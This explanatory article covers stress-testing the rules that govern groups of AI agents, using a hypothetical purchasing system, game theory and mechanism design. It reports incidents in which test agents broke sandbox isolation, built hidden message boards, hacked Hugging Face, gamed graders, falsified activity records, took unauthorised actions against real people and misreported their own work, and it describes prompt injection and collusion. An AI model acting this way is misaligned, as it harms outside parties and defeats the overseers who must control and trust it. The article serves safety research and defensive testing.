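# Stress-testing the rules that govern groups of AI agents

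## What are the rules of a multi-agent deployment, and who might break them?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) in a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and observe the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can send an e-mail, read the reply and try something else. A multi-agent system links two or more agents, so that one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a message, a call to another program, or a file that one agent writes and another reads later.

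Every multi-agent system runs under deployment rules, which are any rules, in code or in a prompt (the written instructions a model receives), that set how its agents communicate, delegate, decide, escalate or share costs. A group can fail under its rules even when each agent does well by itself. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A stress test is a deliberate search for conditions under which a deployment rule gives a harmful result.

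### A purchasing system with four agents and one human

A hypothetical company buys its supplies through AI agents. Employees send their requests to a manager agent. The manager is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. It finds a seller, gets a quotation and sends the file to three reviewer agents. The price reviewer compares the quotation with market prices. The supplier reviewer checks that the seller exists and delivers what it sells. The budget reviewer checks that the department needs the goods and that the company has money left for them. Each reviewer votes yes or no, or abstains if it lacks the documents for its check. If the yes votes outnumber the no votes, the manager places the order, but orders above $10,000 first go to a human finance officer.

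The agents exchange messages, which are short texts with a few fixed fields such as seller, amount and delivery date. They also have a shared memory, a store of information that several agents can use. Here it is a ledger of past orders and the money left in the quarter's budget. Only the manager writes to the ledger, and it subtracts each order from the budget at the end of the day. Each review starts afresh, with no record of the other reviews under way. The three reviewers run on the same model with different prompts, and the manager runs on another model. These models and prompts are the system's population, and the company could replace them without changing the rules.

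The reviewers look up prices and company records through a shared account with a commercial database, which allows 600 lookups a day. The company also keeps a score for each reviewer. A reviewer earns points for each completed review, however it votes, and loses points when an order it voted for turns out badly. The score matters because the prompt instructs the reviewer to keep it high, and because the company drops combinations of model and prompt that score poorly.

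A protocol is a set of deployment rules that fixes the order and form of an interaction, such as this vote. The word comes from computer networking, where a protocol specifies the format, sequence and meaning of messages so that different kinds of machines can interpret one another's messages (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026). Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to meet the same need among agents from different makers, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. An agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). A separate standard, MCP, connects agents to tools and data. The supplier reviewer could use A2A to ask a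 credit agency's agent for a report on an unknown seller, but the company's own rules would still govern whether to believe the answer.

It is hard to say how common such systems are. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, says more than 150 organisations support the protocol and describes production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected agents were still rare, apart from coding tools in which one agent starts several workers. Not every system has a manager. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues also describes swarms, in which agents work on one problem with nobody in charge, and looser networks, in which each department's agent has its own standing task.

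### Six families of rule

The purchasing system needs at least one rule of each of the following kinds.

| Family | What the rule settles | Rule in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Who may send what to whom, and when | Reviewers receive the file from the manager and vote before they see one another's votes |
| Delegation | Who may pass on a task, and with what authority | The manager assigns reviews; only the manager can spend money; the supplier reviewer may ask an outside agent for a report |
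| Voting | How several judgments become one decision | An order passes if yes votes outnumber no votes; abstentions count for neither side |
| Escalation | When an agent must pass a decision to a human or a higher authority | Orders above $10,000 go to the finance officer |
| Coordination over shared resources | How members divide something finite | One budget and one database account, first come, first served |
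| Allocation of losses | Who bears the cost when the group fails | Every reviewer that voted yes loses points |

Other papers divide the rules a little differently. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, lists hierarchy and audit as separate dimensions, and gives retries, reassignment, throttling, shutdown and budget penalties as forms that a loss can take for an agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add timing, the conditions for stopping, and what happens when an agent fails to respond. They treat all of this as a separate layer between the information available to the system and the agents that use it. This separation makes it possible to test a rule, because the company could replace its voting rule without changing any model or document.

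Delegating a task passes on authority as well as work. In a delegation chain, a task may pass from an employee to the manager, then to the supplier reviewer, then to the credit agency's agent. If the rules are vague about whose authority counts at each step, the manager can become a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions to take an action for a requester who isn't entitled to it.

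It also matters whether a rule is enforced in code or only stated in a prompt. The $10,000 limit is in code, so the software holds the order until the finance officer responds. The instruction to abstain when documents are missing is only in the prompts, and a model may overlook it. Rules can change from one form to the other. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that in the protocol's stable version, the streaming rules "stopped being advice and started raising errors".

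### Four sources of failure

An outsider has no role in the system but can put text where an agent will read it. For example, a dishonest seller might add a line to its quotation instructing the reviewing model to approve it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because language models do not reliably separate the text they should judge from the instructions they should follow.

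An insider is a legitimate member of the group that works against the group's goal. Suppose someone has tampered with the supplier reviewer so that it favours one seller. It has a real vote, the other agents accept its messages as a colleague's, and those messages can all look normal. The harm it can do depends on the rules. Its yes vote has no effect if both other reviewers vote no, but it decides the outcome alone if they both abstain.

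*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts attackers by position. An attacker may be outside the system, act through a user's account, control one of the agents, or control infrastructure such as the coordinator or the shared memory. For example, an attacker who controlled the purchasing company's ledger would have little need for a vote. A group can also fail with no attacker in any of these positions.

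A self-interested member pursues its own reward and harms the group only where the rules reward it for doing so. In the purchasing system, a reviewer earns the same for a yes as for an abstention, but it can lose points after a yes and never after an abstention. A reviewer that maximises its score will therefore abstain whenever it has doubts and leave the decision to the others. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe a similar case, in which an agent that carries out tasks overstates its success to the agent that checks them, because a reversal would hurt its own performance figure. Nobody has tampered with the agent. Changing the scoring should change how a self-interested member behaves, whereas an insider would carry on. The two categories can overlap, though. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also warn of "emergent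 insider threats", where badly chosen objectives give agents a reason to attack the agents that check them.

The remaining source of failure is honest agents whose similar choices add up to harm. Suppose the quarter's budget has $30,000 left and four departments each ask for a $9,000 machine on the same morning. The budget reviewer compares each request with the $30,000 in the ledger and correctly finds that it fits, but the four orders together cost $36,000. The finance officer doesn't see any of them because each is under $10,000. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of such failures on a customer who collects credits from several service agents, each within that agent's limit, until the total passes the company's cap. The customer's problem still gets solved, so checking only whether the task was completed would not reveal the failure.

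Agents can also make similar choices because they run on similar models. All three purchasing reviewers run on the same model, so a forged certificate that convinces one may well convince the others. Three yes votes from them are therefore weaker evidence than three votes from independent reviewers.

Testing agents one at a time is most likely to catch an outsider's attack, because a tester can give the price reviewer a doctored quotation and see how it votes. An insider may behave well during its own test, and tests of the two honest reviewers don't involve the insider. A self-interested reviewer has an incentive to abstain and leave the decision to others, but testing it alone won't show this because there is nobody else to decide. The budget reviewer answers correctly on each order, and the error appears only when the orders are added together.

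Yang and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by removing the connection between the agents and seeing how the failure changes. If it stays the same, it came from a single agent, and a test of that agent could have found it. If it shrinks, the interaction had amplified it. If it disappears, the combination of agents created it. The comparison makes no sense for failures such as collusion, where the harm is itself a relation between agents. Collusion is coordination among agents that harms others and that their principals (the people or organisations they act for) did not authorise. Yang and colleagues add that interaction can also lower risk. In the purchasing vote, for example, an instruction that fools one reviewer still has to get past two more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners,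 also allows for the distinction by listing structural risks under a separate heading from behavioural risks.

### Games between agents

Game theory provides terms for describing self-interested members. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A description of a game lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

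Sharing a database account puts the reviewers in a game. Suppose 20 orders arrive each day. For each order, a reviewer can make a quick check, which takes 10 lookups and earns 2 points, or a thorough one, which takes 20 lookups and earns 3. The reviewers work through the orders in step until the 600 lookups run out, and the remaining orders wait. If all three make quick checks, each order uses 30 lookups, so they finish all 20 orders and earn 40 points each. If one reviewer switches to thorough checks, each order uses 40 lookups, so they finish only 15. The one that switched earns 45 points, and the other two earn 30 each. The table gives one reviewer's points for every case, excluding penalties for bad orders.

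| The other two reviewers make | Points for quick checks | Points for thorough checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks, both | 40 | 45 |
| One quick, one thorough | 30 | 36 |
| Thorough checks, both | 24 | 30 |

Thorough checks earn a reviewer more in every row. If each reviewer maximizes its own score, all three make thorough checks, each ends the day with 30 points instead of the 40 it could have had, and half the orders wait. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium. The game is a social dilemma, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The rule for the account creates the dilemma. If each reviewer had 200 lookups of its own, quick checks would earn it 40 points and thorough checks 30, whatever the others did.

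An equilibrium follows from the payoffs and does not by itself predict what a language model will do. Training may lead a model to share where a calculating player would not, or the model may miss the incentive. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also point out that each answer from a language model is a sample from a range of possible answers, so the same agents under the same rule can reach different outcomes on two runs.

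### Attacking a model and attacking a rule

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A red team testing a single model looks for inputs that make it produce what its training should prevent, such as private data or dangerous instructions. The model's output shows whether an attack worked, and the usual fix is more training or a filter.

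A tester can attack a rule without modifying any model by varying the circumstances: which documents are missing, what order messages arrive in, what a member of the group stands to gain, which models fill the roles, and whether one of them is an insider. The tester judges success by what happens to the group or the people it serves. Chen calls a controlled version of this testing "institutional red-teaming."

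The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Ma and colleagues do this by asking which property each step must preserve. For example, repeated payments must stay within a shared limit, and delegation must preserve the requester's identity and permissions. For the purchasing vote, one such property might be that orders go only to sellers someone has checked.

Suppose a new seller sends a quotation without registration papers, and the department that wants the goods forgets to explain why it needs them. The supplier reviewer and the budget reviewer abstain, as their prompts require. The price is good, so the price reviewer votes yes. The order passes by one vote to none, and the manager buys from a seller whose existence nobody has confirmed. No agent broke an instruction, so retraining the reviewers to follow their prompts more closely would change nothing. The fault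 is in how the rule treats abstentions, and the scoring makes it worse by giving reviewers a reason to abstain. Requiring two yes votes would stop this order, but it would still let an unchecked seller through whenever the price and the budget were both in order, so the company would have to test the repaired rule as well.

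## What have incidents and live trials shown?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately from one another found a way to exchange messages and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

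### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to obtain a secret string. Each agent had instructions in the prompt to use only the named flaw. A sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, was supposed to keep each agent off the internet and apart from the others.

OpenAI had weakened the usual protections to measure the models' full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse hacking requests. It had also turned off the monitoring it uses for agents in its products, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and automatic reviews of risky actions. It kept general security monitoring of the network on.

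The agents were never fully isolated. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they needed to install software, so the company gave many of them the same login to a shared store of software packages. This let agents leave messages for each other there without breaking into anything. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too. Heavy traffic from agents took the store down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and removed the shared login. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents set up a new message board by another route. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

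The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the named flaws, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting its string. The agents went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how this imagined grader worked. Stress tests therefore have to consider agents' beliefs about the rules as well as the rules themselves.

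More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that the attack spread by example. One agent did write in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

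Running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the board would give a better answer. Yang and colleagues recommend this method for separating a group's failures from those of its members. Outsiders can't make this comparison here because OpenAI has locked away the research model that ran about 95% of the agents.

The agents also helped one another more than self-interest would explain. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Several of them reasoned that their own score was already lost, so they had little left to lose, but others shared discoveries with no visible benefit to themselves. A model in which every agent maximised its own score would have predicted far more free-riding than the investigators saw.

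### The rules the agents made for themselves

The agents had no official rules for working together, so they invented some. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, although nobody had given it authority over the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

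The vetoes sometimes restrained the group. An agent that had gained access to somebody's e-mail account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). In another case, an agent announced a risky step, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and did so when nobody replied within about 40 seconds. This rule has the same weakness as the purchasing vote, in which an order can pass because the reviewers who might have objected abstain.

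Anyone could also post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI partly attributes the agents' readiness to cooperate to training. It teaches its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that should have stayed separate, rose sharply.

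### Two failures to escalate

No agent told a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

OpenAI's staff also had trouble escalating warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to the agents' first message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the company rebuilt the package store a week later, the leaders handling incidents did not know how significant the board was. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The company says its current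 monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

A tester could have checked the isolation rule beforehand by giving several agents unsolvable tasks and seeing whether anything one agent wrote could reach another. The tester could have checked the escalation rules by giving agents a way to report a broken task and watching whether they used it. A drill with a mild but odd alert would have shown whether the on-call staff knew when to stop a run.

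OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and stresses that its products run under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, it found that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems can fall to less than 1% of its original level when they use the software and system prompt of its coding product. This is good evidence that deployment rules matter, but OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the experiments don't show which caused the drop.

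The outside investigation also has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading, and the investigators suspect it judged the agents too charitably. Their earlier set of transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered only from a much fuller set that roughly 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in what appear to have been small trials.

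### Test runs that shared the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller case in August 2026. It had tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks that the agents had to break into. AISI treated the runs as independent, but had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

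Only part of this concerns agents influencing one another, because the invented supporters were accounts that one agent controlled. Separately, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had made. Agents in later runs found and used them. AISI doesn't report how many did so or how much it helped them.

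The dispute is over how surprising this was. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour, and adds that it never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible, but agents misbehaved even in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The rule to test here is the separation between runs. A tester could check whether a later run can find anything left by an earlier one, without having to judge what the agents believed.

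Another group of OpenAI agents had got around a similar rule in June. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that they were assigned to look things up online and weren't supposed to be able to post anything, but they managed to post on an obscure German wiki. Researchers later counted 18,000 messages there, in which agents asked for answers and pooled results. In all three cases, the designers thought of the agents as separate, but the agents shared a place where one could leave something for another to find.

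### A reporting channel that nobody was reading

In a Google DeepMind trial summarised by Clark, researchers let agents communicate from the beginning. The 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted solution. In the prompt, the researchers forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit. The agents could also report bugs and grievances through a private channel.

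In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and its false proof appeared in the library alongside the genuine ones. Other agents copied the trick, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Nine agents used the trick readily and five more after hesitating. Some of those five reasoned that the warning must be a bluff, since the false proofs were passing. Others gave up on honest work because a problem left the pool as soon as any agent got credit for it, so a slow genuine proof earned nothing.

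More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it. Twenty-four refused to cheat and took some action against it, such as filing bug reports or warning the others, and one stopped work in protest. The remaining 62 never noticed the trick. The objectors couldn't stop the cheating because nobody was monitoring the reporting channel at the time and the agents had no way to challenge a solution or remove it from the library.

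This was a single simulation, so the proportions could differ in another, but it shows several rules failing together. The ban on cheating existed only in the prompt, the credit rule rewarded agents for breaking it, and the sharing rule spread the method. A tester could plant one false proof and measure how long a report takes to reach someone who can act on it. Withholding credit until a second check would also remove some of the pressure on honest agents.

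### Six agents and twenty researchers

In the incidents so far, agents misbehaved in pursuit of a task. Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what happens when people put pressure on agents that are only trying to be helpful. They ran six agents on a live server for two weeks, with e-mail accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat service and the ability to run commands. Each agent was supposed to serve its owner's interests. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and some trying to make them fail.

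The rule that an agent answers to its owner proved weak. In each of the following cases, an agent acted as a confused deputy, meaning that it was led to misuse its authority on behalf of someone else. Agents carried out many requests from people who were not their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 e-mail records. Another promised a non-owner to keep a secret. It had no tool for deleting the e-mail that contained the secret, so it wiped its whole local e-mail setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server. In another case, an agent detected someone posing as its owner in a familiar channel but was fooled by the same trick in a new channel, where it had no earlier messages to compare.

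Some of the cases involved influence between agents. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a "constitution" in a document that the researcher could still edit. Later additions led the agent to try to get other agents to shut down, and it shared the document with another agent without being asked. Two other agents kept up a pointless exchange for more than a week because no rule defined when a conversation was over. But one agent that grew suspicious of a researcher's repeated requests warned another, and the two agreed to be more careful.

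These case studies were chosen because they were instructive, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often. The researchers also didn't run the same agents under a stricter rule about ownership, so the study doesn't show how much of the fault lies in the rule and how much in the models. Researchers could test the rule by sending the same request from the owner, a stranger, another agent, and a stranger using the owner's name, then comparing the results.

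### Failures in ordinary work

Groups of agents also fail when nobody is cheating or attacking. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces (full logs of agents working on a task) from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The tasks included programming and mathematics. The researchers read 150 of the traces closely and built a taxonomy called MAST, which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

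Many of the 14 failure types correspond to a missing or badly drafted deployment rule. Agents fail to recognize when to stop, finish too early, ignore what another agent has told them or don't ask when an instruction is unclear. In one trace, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a service with the wrong kind of username. The agent responsible for the service had the correct format but never passed it on. The supervisor never asked for it and gave up after several attempts. A rule requiring an agent to explain any error it returns might have saved the task.

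Human annotators agreed closely on which failures a trace contained, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labelled the larger collection, and its agreement with the humans was lower, at 0.77. High agreement means that people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't establish what caused a failure. For example, "ignored another agent's input" could describe a model's mistake or the effect of a rule that made the message hard to find.

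The models in the study are old, mainly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, along with open models of the same period, and newer ones may fail differently. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face incident posted more than 19,000 questions and requests to one another in under a week, so failing to ask was hardly their main weakness. MAST is still a useful checklist of what to look for, but its frequencies aren't a reliable guide to how often a system built today will fail in each way.

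### Do the incidents support general lessons?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, draws four lessons from the OpenAI and AISI cases and a third that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In the third case, a hacking group used Claude agents for espionage and divided the work so that each part looked harmless. Anderson couldn't use the findings of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which was published the same day.

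The best-supported lesson is that a group can lack the safety properties of its members. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have also shown theoretically that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. Wijk and colleagues judged, without a single agent for comparison, that the agents on the board achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have. However, Anderson cites Anthropic results in which groups and individual agents found similar numbers of software flaws with the same amount of computation.

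Anderson also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, and recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family. The Hugging Face attack fits this warning, as nearly all the agents ran on one model. But in the DeepMind trial, 100 agents on the same model split into cheats, objectors and agents that noticed nothing. Sharing a model evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and what each agent saw made a difference.

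The claim that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals has the least support. Anderson reasons that agents with large goals need allies more, and that clearing out such groups leaves the most persistent and covert ones. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, because the OpenAI agents never aimed for much more than passing their test. Anderson also writes that OpenAI erased the first message board without detecting it, but OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that on-call staff had come across the board in June. The board therefore returned at least as much because a warning was not passed on as because of any skill the agents had at hiding.

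It also seems that training agents against one failure can encourage another. Agents that cooperate readily may collude, as OpenAI's account of its training suggests, while agents that hold firmly to their own task may fight, as they did when Anthropic gave several of them conflicting goals in one codebase. This is a reason to retest a rule whenever the population of agents changes.

There is more evidence of misbehaviour by AI agents in general than by groups of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That total isn't limited to group failures, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs went well. AISI reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, but most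 of those actions had nothing to do with other agents.

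## What can mechanism design predict before any agent is run?

A tester can find some weaknesses in a rule with arithmetic, before paying for any model calls. The methods come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for participants who hold private information. A game theorist works out how players will behave in a given game, whereas a mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it.

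In the purchasing system, a reviewer's private information is what it has found out about an order, and the company sees only its vote. If a reviewer can get a result it prefers by voting against what it found, the rule gives it a reason to mislead the company. To check for this, the tester must write down what each participant can report, what the rule does with every combination of reports, and which results each participant prefers.

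### Rules under which lying never pays

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting what it knows or wants, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $90 to an agent. Bidding $90 is never worse than any other bid, because the agent's bid affects only whether it wins, and the other bids set the price. If the highest rival bid is $80, bidding $90 wins the item for $80. Bidding more changes nothing, and bidding $75 loses the item. If the highest rival bid is $95, the agent can win only by bidding more than $95, and it would then pay $95 for an item worth $90 to it.

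A yes-or-no majority vote is also strategyproof if each voter cares only about the outcome, because voting against an order you want can never help it pass. The reviewers in the purchasing vote also care about their scores, so a reviewer who wants an order approved can still do better by abstaining than by voting yes. The tester therefore has to count everything an agent gets out of a decision.

A strategyproof rule prevents an agent from gaining by lying alone, but a group may still gain by lying together. A rule is group strategyproof if no group can misreport in a way that leaves every member better off. A stricter version also rules out lies that help one member without hurting the others. The second-price auction fails both tests once bidders can pay one another. If three agents value the item at $90, $80 and $50 and bid honestly, the winner pays $80. If the $80 agent colludes with the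 winner by staying out, the winner pays $50 and the two can share the $30 saved. A yes-or-no vote is group strategyproof as long as nobody pays for votes, because everyone who dislikes the result has already voted against it.

### What extra rounds of negotiation can't fix

The revelation principle limits what a designer can achieve by adding rounds of bidding or negotiation when agents misreport. If any rule, however elaborate, produces an outcome in equilibrium, then a direct rule, in which participants only report their private information, can produce the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

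The proof works by constructing the direct rule. Consider a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, with two bidders whose values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. Under the direct rule, the bidders instead report their values to a program, which bids half the reported value for each of them. A bidder that reports its value honestly gets the bid it would have chosen for itself, so it has no reason to lie.

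This construction requires the designer to know the equilibrium strategies, and therefore what the participants want. The participants must be able to express everything relevant in their reports, and must trust the operator to apply the rule as announced. In the example, reporting honestly is the best strategy against an honest rival whose value is unknown, but an agent with a value of $90 that learned its rival had reported $40 would do better to report $41 and pay $20.50 instead of $45. The direct rule is strategyproof only if the strategies in the original rule were best no matter what the others did.

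The principle mostly helps a tester rule things out. If no direct rule with honest reporting can reach a goal, more negotiation won't reach it either. But the principle doesn't guarantee that an existing rule encourages honesty, or that agents will settle on the honest equilibrium if there are others. A round of discussion may also be worth having because agents can catch one another's mistakes, a benefit outside the theory.

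### Votes with three or more options

Voting rules face a harder limit, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may hold any ranking of the options. Then either one voter always gets its favourite, or some voter can gain by misreporting its ranking in at least one situation.

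Relaxing one of these conditions can make a strategyproof rule possible. Letting a randomly chosen reviewer decide is strategyproof, although it ignores what the others know. Restricting the preferences can work too. Suppose three reviewers must settle how many machines to buy. Their ideal numbers are 10, 20 and 50, and each likes a result less the further it is from its ideal. If the company takes the average, it buys about 27, and the reviewer that wants 50 can get 50 by reporting 120. If the company takes the median, or middle report, it buys 20, and that reviewer can't raise the number by exaggerating.

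The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the purchasing vote, which has only two outcomes. It would apply if the reviewers ranked three quotations. The tester would then know in advance that a manipulable case exists, so finding one would reveal little. The useful questions are how often such cases arise, how much they harm the group, and how much a voter must know about the other ballots to exploit them. Researchers at Nokia studied frequency by simulating elections from Netflix users' film ratings and counting, for each voting rule, the elections in which some group of voters would benefit from voting strategically.

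### Four reviewers and three quotations

Suppose four reviewers rank quotations A, B and C by the Borda count. Each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. The highest total wins, and A wins any tie. Two reviewers prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone votes honestly, A and B get 6 points each and A wins the tie.

One of B's supporters can change this. The table shows every ballot it could submit while the other three stay honest.

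| Ballot | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B > A > C (honest) | 6 | 6 | 0 | A |
| B > C > A | 5 | 6 | 1 | B |
| A > B > C | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| A > C > B | 7 | 4 | 1 | A |
| C > A > B | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| C > B > A | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |

The reviewer thinks C is the worst of the three but moves it above A. This takes a point from A, and B wins 6 to 5.

This lie does little damage by itself, since A and B were already tied. But A's supporters can lie in the same way. If one of them moves C above B, A and B tie at 5 and A wins again. If all four reviewers lie this way, each option gets 4 points. No reviewer can then improve its result by changing only its own ballot, so this is an equilibrium. C, which all four consider the worst, loses only because ties go to A.

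### Regret as a search target

A participant's regret is the largest gain it could have made by misreporting, assuming that the other reports stay the same. To calculate it, the tester assigns a value to each outcome for each participant. Suppose a reviewer values its favourite quotation at 2, its second choice at 1 and its last at 0. B's supporter gets 1 by being honest and could have had 2, so its regret is 1. A's supporters have a regret of 0 because their favourite has already won. As a formula:

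regret = (value of the result under the best possible report) − (value of the result under the honest report)

A rule is strategyproof exactly when regret is zero for every participant in every situation. This turns the definition into a search procedure:

1. Choose a situation by giving each participant a true ranking.
2. Work out the result if everyone reports honestly.
3. Replace one participant's report with every other report it could make, and work out the result each time.
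4. Record the largest gain and the report that produced it.
5. Repeat for the other participants and for new situations, then check what the most profitable lies would cost the group.

With four reviewers and three options, there are 1,296 combinations of true rankings. For each one, the tester must try 20 changed ballots, so the full search takes about 26,000 counts, which a computer can do easily. But the work grows quickly with the number of options, and ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. To test for collusion, the tester must also try combinations of the colluding reviewers' ballots, and even two reviewers ranking five options can submit 14,400 of them.

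When agents report in free text, there is no finite list of possible reports, so the tester can only try a sample. One profitable lie shows that the rule isn't strategyproof, but failing to find one proves that the rule is strategyproof only if the search covered every case.

### Duplicate identities and bought votes

A search over ballots treats the list of voters as fixed, but an agent that can join under two names may not need to lie on its ballots to change the result. If one of B's supporters adds a copy of itself and all five ballots are honest, B wins 8 to 7. Security researchers call such duplicates sybils. Even a strategyproof yes-or-no vote fails if one member can vote twice. Copying an agent is easy, and in AISI's tests an agent invented people to vouch for its code.

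Duplicate options can also change the result under the Borda count. Suppose B's seller submits a second, slightly worse quotation, which all four reviewers rank just below B. Each ballot now gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and B beats A by 10 to 8, even though no reviewer has lied or changed its mind about A and B.

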